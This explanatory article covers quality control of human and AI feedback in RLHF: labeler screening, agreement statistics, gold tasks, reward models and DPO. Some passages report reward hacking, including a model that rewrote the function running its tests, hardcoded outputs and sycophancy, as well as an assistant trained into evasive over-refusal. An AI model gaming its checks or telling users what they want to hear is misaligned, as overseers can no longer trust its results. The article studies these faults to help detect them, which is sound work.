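# Quality Control of Human and AI Feedback in Model Training: Checking Labelers, Monitoring Reward Models and Detecting Reward Hacking

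## How human and AI feedback trains a model, and where errors enter

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but not reliably helpful, truthful or safe, so developers train it further. For some skills they can write a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Much of what people want from a chatbot cannot be checked this way, so developers have people or AI models compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the comparisons, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI model makes some or all of them. Quality control of this feedback means checking the comparisons, the scores a model learns to derive from them, and the behaviour those scores reinforce.

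The method became widely known through InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as labelers for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The labelers wrote example answers, which a pretrained model learned to imitate, and then ranked several model outputs per prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then tuned the first model, called the policy, towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still gives imitation, reward modeling and reinforcement learning as the three stages of the standard pipeline. The method appeals partly because people often find it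 much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

### One prompt, from comparison to new training data

Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on model responses. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source because political positions change. The person giving feedback prefers GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response make one comparison.

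In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that the preferred response in a comparison is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. He also notes that developers try to collect comparisons on outputs from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because different models write in different patterns. PRISM's mix of unrelated models is therefore less suitable as training data, though it works as an illustration.

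Next comes the reward model. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. To connect scores with comparisons they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1.0 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of 2.0 gives about 88%.

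Suppose the reward model initially scores the South African pair the wrong way round, with 1.2 for Zuma and 0.2 for Ramaphosa. It gives the labeler's choice a probability of only 27%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, so the update raises Ramaphosa's score and lowers Zuma's. The strength of the push on the gap between the scores equals the probability the reward model gave to the answer the labeler rejected, which is 0.73 here and falls to 0.27 once Ramaphosa's score is 1.0 higher than Zuma's. This is sensible when the label is right, but it also means that a wrong label pushes hardest on a reward model that had the answer right.

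Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The scores have no natural zero, and a developer can learn little from one score alone. In *Rufus-Air*, an account of how an Amazon team trained an open model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over several public comparison datasets. In one dataset the rejected responses averaged 12.08, and in another the preferred responses averaged −4.23. Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets by these figures.

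Now the policy receives the prompt, writes new responses (rollouts) and gets a score for each. Nobody labels these. The final stage of Rufus-Air's training used 75,815 prompts from a public dataset of human comparisons, and threw away the human labels: the reward model alone scored every rollout. The training algorithm makes responses with better scores more probable and the others less so. Its objective is to maximise

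E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is expected reward, the average score over prompts x and the responses y that the policy π generates. The second term uses KL divergence to measure how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, normally the model it started as. KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, where the ratio is how many times more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. With β at 0.1, the penalty on a response that has become 20 times more probable is 0.1 × ln 20, which reduces its reward by about 0.3 points.

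The penalty is needed because the reward model is most reliable on text like its training data. How much the penalty restrains the policy depends heavily on β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution, in which the ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. The odds between any two responses therefore change by a factor of e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. If the reward model overvalues a closing "please verify this" by 0.3 points, the ideal policy favours that ending by an extra factor of 1.35 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 0.1. Real training runs stop short of the ideal policy, but a small scoring error can still produce a conspicuous pattern in the model's responses.

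This cycle can repeat. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, then using them to train a new reward model and then a new policy. Most of their comparisons, however, came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. When the cycle repeats, the responses that labelers compare already contain any fault that the first round put into the policy.

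### Replacing the labeler, or the reward model

In RLAIF, a model compares the responses instead of a person, and the later training steps can stay the same. In Bai, Kadavath and colleagues' *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers had a model write two responses to each of many harmful prompts. They then asked a model, in a multiple-choice question, which response in each pair was better according to a given principle. The principles came from a list of about ten sentences in ordinary English. The model's answers became the harmlessness comparisons, people still supplied the helpfulness comparisons, and the researchers trained one reward model on both.

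Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested replacing human labelers with an AI labeler. The labeler read instructions, the text and two candidate responses, and the researchers used the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2" as a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for summaries from RLHF. The two methods tied when compared directly. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also tried skipping the reward model and having the AI labeler rate each rollout from 1 to 10 during training, which worked at least as well.

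These results are good for the tasks that Lee and colleagues tried, but they do not mean the labels are correct. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the target is now one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and verbal preferences.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the ideal-policy formula around, so that a response's reward equals β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison both responses share the prompt, so that quantity cancels. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise on the policy itself:

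−log σ( β · log[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β · log[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)] )

A is the preferred response, B the rejected one and σ the logistic function. Each step makes A more probable and B less probable, and the change is larger where the policy's implied ranking is wrong. DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, but it leaves fewer places to check for errors. There is no separate reward model to test beforehand, and in the basic version the policy generates no rollouts during training, so label errors affect the policy directly. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to their policy's own outputs.

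### Four kinds of fault

Labels can be wrong in that they favour answers the developers do not want. Bai and colleagues had earlier trained an assistant that often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They traced this to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, though not necessarily through carelessness.

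A reward model can also learn the wrong cue from accurate labels. *HARVE* (2026), which aims to make reward models more robust, lists legal answers that cite invented cases or add Latin maxims without substance. If the better answer in most comparisons cites cases, the presence of a citation is an easy way to predict the label, and a reward model can score well on its training data without distinguishing real cases from fake ones.

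Such a flaw does little harm until the policy exploits it. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because they happen to raise the reward model's score. Labelers would hardly prefer such text, and it may never have appeared in a comparison, but the policy reached it through optimisation.

Finally, a model's outputs can carry faults into later training data. Chang and colleagues began with 9.01 million examples for their model to imitate, drawn from 17 public datasets, several of which contain responses written by earlier models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. If one of those earlier models often invented citations, the new model would learn to do the same by imitation, before any reward model had scored its responses, so a search through its rewards would not find the origin.

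Invented citations could come from any of the four, and each needs a different fix. Relabeling comparisons won't correct a habit the model learned from imitation data. If the reward model scores answers higher for citing sources, it will still do so after the imitation data is cleaned.

### Reward hacking, over-optimization and unfamiliar inputs

Reward hacking occurs when a response gets its score through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing what the developers intended. A single rollout at any point in training can be a hack.

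Over-optimization concerns a whole training run. Lambert describes it as the case where optimizing the stand-in objective makes the true objective "get better, then get worse", a pattern that researchers have measured. He distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimized policy also earns higher scores on new prompts, but those scores no longer track quality.

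A reward model can misjudge unfamiliar inputs even when the policy is not exploiting it. If it learned from short chat answers, it may score a long technical answer badly, and the score is as likely to be too low as too high. Lee and colleagues call a reward model "stale" when the policy has changed so much that its responses no longer resemble those in the comparisons the reward model was trained on. Chang and colleagues had a related problem when they tried prompts with complex instructions, which their reward model could not score consistently. Reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

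The three tend to occur together. Wang and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data. Superficial features dominate the score for these outputs. But a policy can hack the reward on 2% of prompts while its average quality still improves. This is hacking without over-optimisation, and a developer who watches only the average would miss it.

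### Rewards from tests

Some reinforcement learning uses automatic checks instead of a preference reward, which is a score from a reward model trained on comparisons. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer, for instance by running unit tests on code that the policy wrote. The developers of the language model Mellum2 chose this kind of reward because all their prompts allowed an unambiguous automatic check and they wanted to avoid a reward model whose noise could dominate training (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). Chang and colleagues used both kinds of reward and put the preference reward last, to shorten the time the policy spent optimizing their most hackable reward.

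Tests are harder to game than a reward model, but a model can still pass them without solving the problem. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming problems, with 3.0 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. A loophole in the setup let the model's code redefine the function that runs the tests, and the model learned to do this without any prompting or preparation. Models can also hack the reward without altering the tests, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs. The paper's list of recent hacks in leading companies' models includes bypassed code evaluators as well as conversational habits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a fascination with goblins.

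This distinction matters when reading research on detection, because much of the recent evidence comes from tasks with automatic checks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, observe that benchmarks for reward hacking typically cover one setting, such as chess or coding agents with access to tests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) is limited to code by design. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) is deliberately broad, merging eleven public datasets, but it also draws heavily on tasks with automatic checks. Of the 5,021 free-form items on which it evaluates detectors, 2,353 belong to categories in which a model games an automatic check, rewrites the code that computes its reward or interferes with the test environment. Another 2,261 concern style, which sounds closer to preference rewards,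 though the example given is a recommendation letter scored partly by how often it uses positive words. The collection covers sycophancy only in multiple-choice questions.

The tilt toward test tampering makes sense because tampering can be verified. If a program overwrote its tests, an investigator can restore them and run the program again. No equivalent procedure settles whether a warm, agreeable answer about someone's business plan was sycophantic or simply correct. A detector's accuracy on tampered tests is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect flattery, and Quan and colleagues caution that a strong result on one dataset is little evidence that a detector will work on another.

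## Collecting human comparisons and measuring agreement

Before anyone compares two responses, a developer has to write instructions, choose labelers, design the answer options and decide how many people will judge each pair. These choices affect what the labels mean, but few developers publish them. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best public examples of human preference data with a documented method. InstructGPT is an older example.

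### Instructions and screening

Labelers need a rule for comparing responses when each is better in a different respect. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, since this was what the researchers cared about. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from those the evaluators applied. Measuring agreement would not have exposed this mismatch, because labelers can agree with each other while all following the wrong rule.

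*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gave labelers a fixed order of criteria, starting with following the prompt's instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity. It defined one answer as "much better" when it is correct and the other isn't, and as "slightly better" only when the two don't differ in correctness or in following instructions. In one example, the prompt asks for a list marked with lower-case letters starting from d. One response does this, while the other uses capitals and gets facts wrong, so the first is much better. If everything else is equal, labelers should prefer the shorter answer, which biases the data slightly toward brevity.

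Detailed rules can also raise agreement while making the labels less meaningful. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a UCLA study of television violence that aimed for high agreement between its coders. The study achieved this, but it placed *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. One safeguard is to do the task before writing the rules. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few hired labelers before drafting instructions for a larger group.

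Screening usually involves a trial task. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, researchers tested 50 candidates on ten easy pairs and recruited 16 who got at least nine right. The training course for *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in the NVIDIA series, ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Easy items catch carelessness and misunderstandings, but a developer can learn little from them about how someone will judge a close pair.

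Ouyang and colleagues screened candidate labelers by how often they agreed with the researchers on rankings and on flagging sensitive content, with a soft cutoff of 75%. They also scored answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. Yet a separate group from the same vendors, hired without this test, agreed with one another 77% of the time, against 73% for the screened labelers. The test evidently did not raise agreement, though it was mainly meant to find people who would notice harmful content. Selecting people who agree with the researchers also brings the researchers' preferences into the labels.

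### Ratings, comparisons and ties

A developer can ask labelers to score each response or to choose between two. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked for both. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, labelers consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the choices showed differences that scores on a five-point scale did not.

Asking people to choose between two responses doesn't necessarily make them agree much more than asking them to rate each one. In a workshop paper, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students relabel 720 items from Anthropic's public comparison data. Two students judged each item, and each did so in both formats at different times, rating each response from 1 to 5 and choosing A, B or neither. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of items when they chose directly and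 on 54% when their ratings determined the choice. The same student's choice matched across the two formats only 60% of the time.

Labelers also disagreed on different sets of items depending on the format, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance probably explains part of this, because each item had only two labelers, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Still, a developer who plans to train on comparisons has good reason to collect comparisons, and shouldn't assume that the items people disagreed on when rating are the ones they will disagree on when comparing.

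How to handle ties is another choice. InstructGPT's instructions encouraged labelers to mark ties, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties from reward-model training. The labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. The reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together and treated each as a separate example, even though all the comparisons from one ranking reflect one person's judgment of one prompt.

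HelpSteer2-Preference allowed no ties. Labelers chose one of six levels, from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), or marked both responses as invalid. The aim was to prevent neutral answers and make labelers look harder for differences. But 22% of the samples still averaged zero across labelers, and the researchers excluded them. Forcing a choice had turned individual indecision into disagreement between labelers. A developer who collects only one label per pair would not see this, because a forced guess is recorded in the same way as a firm preference.

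Strength ratings help here if they carry real information. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied each comparison's training loss by its strength rating, from 1 to 3, and raised their reward model's score on a public benchmark from 91.5 to 92.7. Strong preferences may also be more stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first called one much better (74%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called one slightly better (59%). With so few pairs, the gap could be due to chance.

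"Much better" may not mean the same thing to different vendors' labelers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used specialists with relevant degrees, software experience or language fluency. One vendor's labelers mostly gave clear preferences, while the other's scores clustered near zero, meaning little or no preference. The vendors may have trained their labelers differently, but their prompts also differed. Giving both groups some of the same pairs would show whether the labelers themselves rate differently.

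The order in which responses are shown also needs checking. In HelpSteer2-Preference, labelers preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have supplied the second response more often, or labelers may have favoured what they read last. Randomising the order rules out the difference in models as an explanation.

### How many people judge each pair

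Because of cost, most InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeler each. The summarization researchers also usually collected one label per comparison, but they drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool, which is enough to measure agreement.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair. They kept the three most similar answers and discarded the pair if those answers spanned more than two points. For example, answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is discarded. This rule removed 10% of tasks. For the other pairs, they averaged the three answers and rounded to the nearest whole number. They also removed pairs that scored zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

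### Agreement statistics

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labelers give the same answer. Suppose two labelers judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Labeler 2 chooses A | Labeler 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 chooses A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Labeler 1 chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 75 pairs, or 75%. Some of that would happen by luck. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose A on 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs and both would choose B on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, so chance agreement is 51%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

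κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If developers randomise the order of the responses and allow no ties, chance agreement stays near 50%, and kappa is roughly 2p − 1, where p is the raw agreement rate.

Kappa can be low even when labelers almost always agree, if one answer dominates. In a check on the data for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about remembered preferences, one person accepted all 200 pairs and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. It is safer to report both raw agreement and kappa.

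For graded answers, weighted kappa counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one. The two formats that Dsouza and Kovatchev compared have nearly the same weighted kappa, at 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for choices derived from ratings.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. In the example, D_o is 0.25. The pool contains 115 As and 85 Bs, so two random labels differ 49% of the time, and alpha is again about 0.49. Alpha also works with more than two labelers, missing labels and graded scales. Kraus and Kroll recommend Cohen's kappa for two people and alpha when not everyone sees every item. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used an ordinal version of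 alpha because not everyone saw every item and people rated how similar responses were on a five-point scale.

Filtering can inflate any of these statistics. In HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels, 0.843 after outliers and pairs with wide disagreement were removed, and 0.878 after zeros were also removed. HelpSteer2-Preference interprets this as good reliability, but most of the rise comes from the filtering itself. If three labelers picked among the six levels at random and a developer kept only the pairs on which their answers spanned at most two points, weighted kappa on those pairs would be about 0.83. The real labelers were certainly not guessing, since random answers would have led to 72% of the pairs being discarded. The raw kappa and the share of pairs discarded are therefore more informative than the final kappa.

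### What 75% agreement implies

Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, that each labeler finds it with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75

This gives p = (1 + √0.5) / 2, or about 85%. A majority of three labelers is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 94%, but labeling each pair three times means covering fewer pairs. With 3,000 labels, a team can label 3,000 pairs once and get about 440 wrong, or label 1,000 pairs three times, take the majority, and get about 60 wrong.

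The summarization project offers a partial check. Its labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time, which implies each was right about 83% of the time. If the researchers were equally accurate, a majority of three labelers should agree with a researcher on about 78% of comparisons. The measured figure was 77%, up from 72% for single labels. The match is good, but this check can't detect mistakes that labelers and researchers share.

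Those mistakes can greatly reduce accuracy. If 10% of pairs contain a fluent false claim that nobody checks, so that everyone picks the wrong response, then 75% overall agreement implies that each labeler is right only 75% of the time, and a majority of three only 83%. Checking the claims would help with the affected pairs, but adding labelers would not. HelpSteer2-Preference's guidelines told labelers to search the internet when unsure.

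Some pairs may also have no right answer. If everyone agrees on half the pairs and the population splits evenly on the other half, two people will again agree 75% of the time, even though nobody has made an error. On the divided pairs, the majority vote of three people depends only on which three were asked.

### Noise, real differences or no preference

The literature survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the labelers, and separates systematic from random variation. Researchers differ over which of these dominates in preference data.

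Majority votes and the filtering in HelpSteer2-Preference assume that disagreement is mainly noise around a correct label. Agreement among researchers in the summarization project gives this some support. They agreed with each other on 65–80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion can reveal a mistake that one person missed, though it can also persuade someone without correcting a mistake. Other results from the same project are a reason to filter cautiously. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to keep than to drop, and excluding labelers with poor agreement did not help the reward model.

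Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreement reflects real differences between people. In two datasets, they found that labelers disagreed on 39% and 24% of pairs, not counting cases where everyone's preference was slight. They read samples of these pairs and found that length played a part in 38% and 44% of them, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. For example, two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Reward models favoured one response in divided pairs about as strongly as in pairs where people agreed, which hid the disagreement.

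The weakness is that Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the text. No labeler judged a pair twice, so it is unclear whether someone who picked the short answer about necklaces always prefers short answers or was in a hurry that day.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) objects that both views assume people have a preference to report. Psychologists and survey researchers have long found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever seems relevant. In PRISM, which asks for scores on a scale of about 100 points, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

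Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which the same person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no underlying preference in 25 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. They had selected the cases for inconsistency, so these proportions can't be taken as estimates for preference data in general. Scores may also vary more than choices, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with clear quality differences probably reflect stable preferences.

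The little direct evidence on comparisons is not reassuring. In the three-day retest described above, people chose the same side on only 68% of pairs overall. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between two responses and then explained their choice. In 200 trials the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and often justified a choice they had not made. The page showed only one response, so some people may have forgotten the wording, and a forgotten choice can still have been sincere. The result is therefore a stronger argument against relying on written justifications, which both HelpSteer preference datasets collect, than against relying on the choices themselves.

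### Telling the explanations apart

More labels from new people can't separate these explanations on their own. The most useful addition is to ask the same people again.

| Source of disagreement | Same person, asked again | Many more labels on the pair | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Sometimes changes | One response wins clearly | Clarify the task, buy more labels, take a majority |
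| Real difference in taste or values | Usually repeats the choice | The split remains | Keep individual labels and decide whose preference applies |
| No stable preference | Often changes, especially with new wording or order | Near-even, or dependent on presentation | Allow "no preference"; drop or downweight the pair |
| Different readings of the instructions | Usually repeats the choice | The split remains | Ask labelers what they think the criterion means, then rewrite it |

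The second and fourth rows look identical in the data. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each will label consistently, and only asking them will reveal the difference. Labelers who share a factual mistake will also be consistent, so an expert needs to check some pairs too.

Labelers can disagree for several reasons within one dataset, and the likely mix of reasons depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll would treat disagreement over how often a name appears in a document as error, but preserve disagreement over whether a text is sexist. For the second kind of task, the choice of labelers becomes part of the specification. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that for text affecting a minority group, a developer might give more weight to labelers from that group.

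Repeating every comparison would be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating a small subset, though they don't know how small it can be. Reversing the response order on the repeats also tests for position effects. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did this and found its labelers highly consistent, but they were judging similarity, which may be easier to judge consistently than quality.

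Dropping inconsistent labelers can also change which prompts count as harmful. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of labelers gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and excluding highly inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, the developer would end up with a stricter standard of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether this filter would produce a better reward model.

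## Finding unreliable labelers

Disagreement between labelers doesn't show whose judgment to trust. A labeler who disagrees with the rest may be clicking at random, or may be the only one who noticed a mistake. Developers have several checks for telling careless or dishonest work from careful work, but none reliably detects when a fluent but wrong answer has fooled a careful labeler.

### Gold tasks

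A gold task is an item with a known answer that a developer mixes into a labeler's ordinary work. Suppose each labeler gets 20 gold tasks and must answer at least 15 correctly. If a labeler has accuracy a and makes errors independently, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · a^k · (1 − a)^(20−k), summed from k = 15 to 20

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tasks the labeler gets right. A labeler with 90% accuracy fails about 1% of the time, and someone who picks at random between two responses passes about 2% of the time. But a labeler with 75% accuracy, who makes two and a half times as many mistakes as the 90% labeler, passes about 62% of the time. Other pass marks give different chances of passing:

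| Labeler's accuracy | 15 of 20 correct | 18 of 20 correct | 83 of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 68% | 99% |
| 75% | 62% | 9% | 4% |
| 50% (random) | 2% | 0.02% | Almost 0 |

A stricter pass mark on a 20-task test removes most of the labelers who are 75% accurate, but also almost a third of the good ones. A 100-task test avoids this, but if one item in twenty is a gold task, a labeler has to finish 2,000 items to complete it.

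Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, modelled a company that can check only a sample of a labeler's work and pays a bonus if the sample passes a statistical test. They concluded that gold tasks should have highly certain answers and look like normal items. In their experiments, such tasks revealed labelers' behaviour better than traditional attention checks, which tell the labeler to give a particular answer.

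Gold tasks need to look like ordinary tasks because a labeler who recognises them can answer them carefully and click at random on everything else. Their correct answers also need to be certain, so, like the easy pairs used to screen candidates, they show little about how a labeler judges close pairs.

### Repeated items, timing and second review

Asking a labeler to judge the same comparison again helps explain disagreement, and it also tests the labeler when the comparison has no certain answer. Repeating pairs in reverse order exposes labelers who click randomly or habitually choose the response on the left, but not those who consistently apply a bad rule, such as always choosing the longer response.

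In Ghafouri and colleagues' study of PluriHarms, removing the people who failed such a check changed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of pairs. This inconsistency would be hard to screen for at hiring, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of it, and it persisted among people who passed attention checks.

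In a second review, another person, often an expert, judges some of the same pairs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes expert review as the industry's main form of quality control, but argues that it can require many samples and proposes checking whether labelers agree with their own earlier choices instead. A rough calculation supports this. According to Wu, researchers and labelers agreed on only 63% of Anthropic's public comparisons, while a random clicker would agree on 50%. Telling an ordinary labeler from a random clicker, with a 5% chance of error either way, would therefore take about 155 reviewed pairs per person. If a careful labeler repeats 68% of their choices, as people did in the three-day retest of ChatGPT answers, the same test would take about 80 repeated pairs and no expert. The two rates come from different data, so the advantage could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

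An expert reviewer can catch a mistake that a labeler makes every time, which repeated items can't reveal. The reviewer should judge the pair before seeing the labeler's choice or reasons. In Wu's experiment with secretly swapped responses, people who missed the swap gave justifications that were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and timing. One person chose a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the accuracy of the other response, which called Lucifer a planet.

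Timing checks take even less work. If a labeler chooses between two 300-word responses after 15 seconds, they would have had to read 2,400 words a minute to finish both. One fast choice is weak evidence of carelessness, because the labeler may have seen an obvious failure in the first line, but hundreds of them are a good reason to check the labeler's work more closely. Slow choices aren't evidence of good labeling, since a labeler can wait before clicking.

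### Estimating reliability without known answers

If several people judge each pair, a developer can estimate their reliability without gold tasks. The problem looks circular, because scoring the labelers requires the true answers, and working out the true answers requires knowing which labelers to trust. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that alternates between the two:

1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
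2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each labeler gives each possible label when a given answer is true. The resulting table is the labeler's confusion matrix.
3. Use the confusion matrices to recalculate the probability of each possible true answer for every pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each pair in proportion to those probabilities, until the estimates settle.

Let y_ij be labeler j's label for pair i, C_j(t, k) the probability that this labeler gives label k when the true answer is t, and π(t) the overall share of pairs with true answer t. Step 3 calculates

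γ_i(t) = π(t) · Π_j C_j(t, y_ij) / Σ_s [π(s) · Π_j C_j(s, y_ij)]

where s runs over all possible answers and γ_i(t) is the probability that t is the true answer for pair i. Step 2 then becomes

C_j(t, k) = Σ_i γ_i(t) · [y_ij = k] / Σ_i γ_i(t)

The sums cover the pairs that labeler j judged, and the square bracket equals 1 if the labeler gave label k and 0 otherwise. The new π(t) is the average of γ_i(t) over all pairs.

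A simpler version has two equally common answers and a single accuracy for each labeler. If a labeler with 90% accuracy chooses A and two labelers with 60% accuracy choose B, the weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore right with probability 0.144 / 0.180, or 80%, even though it lost the vote. The two labelers' choice of B is right with probability 0.2. If one of them also judged two other pairs, and those choices are right with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, that labeler's new estimated accuracy is the average of the three, 0.6.

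The method has no known correct answers to check the labels against. When there are two possible answers, reversing every estimated true answer and replacing each labeler's accuracy a with 1 − a would fit the labels equally well. Starting from the majority vote usually leads the method to the solution that agrees with most labelers. If most labelers believe the same false claims, an expert who spots them gets a low score.

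It also treats labelers' errors as independent given the true answer. If three labelers with 80% accuracy all choose A, the estimated probability of A is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 98%. If all three copied the choice from the same chatbot, the estimate should be only 80%.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) built this estimate into a training method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). The true answer for each pair can be that either response is better or that the two are tied. RGPO drops the pairs whose most probable answer is a tie, then weights the others in the training loss by how strongly the reliable labelers agree. The weighting is fairly mild. With its scaling coefficient at 1, an even split gets a weight of 0.50 and a unanimous vote gets 0.88.

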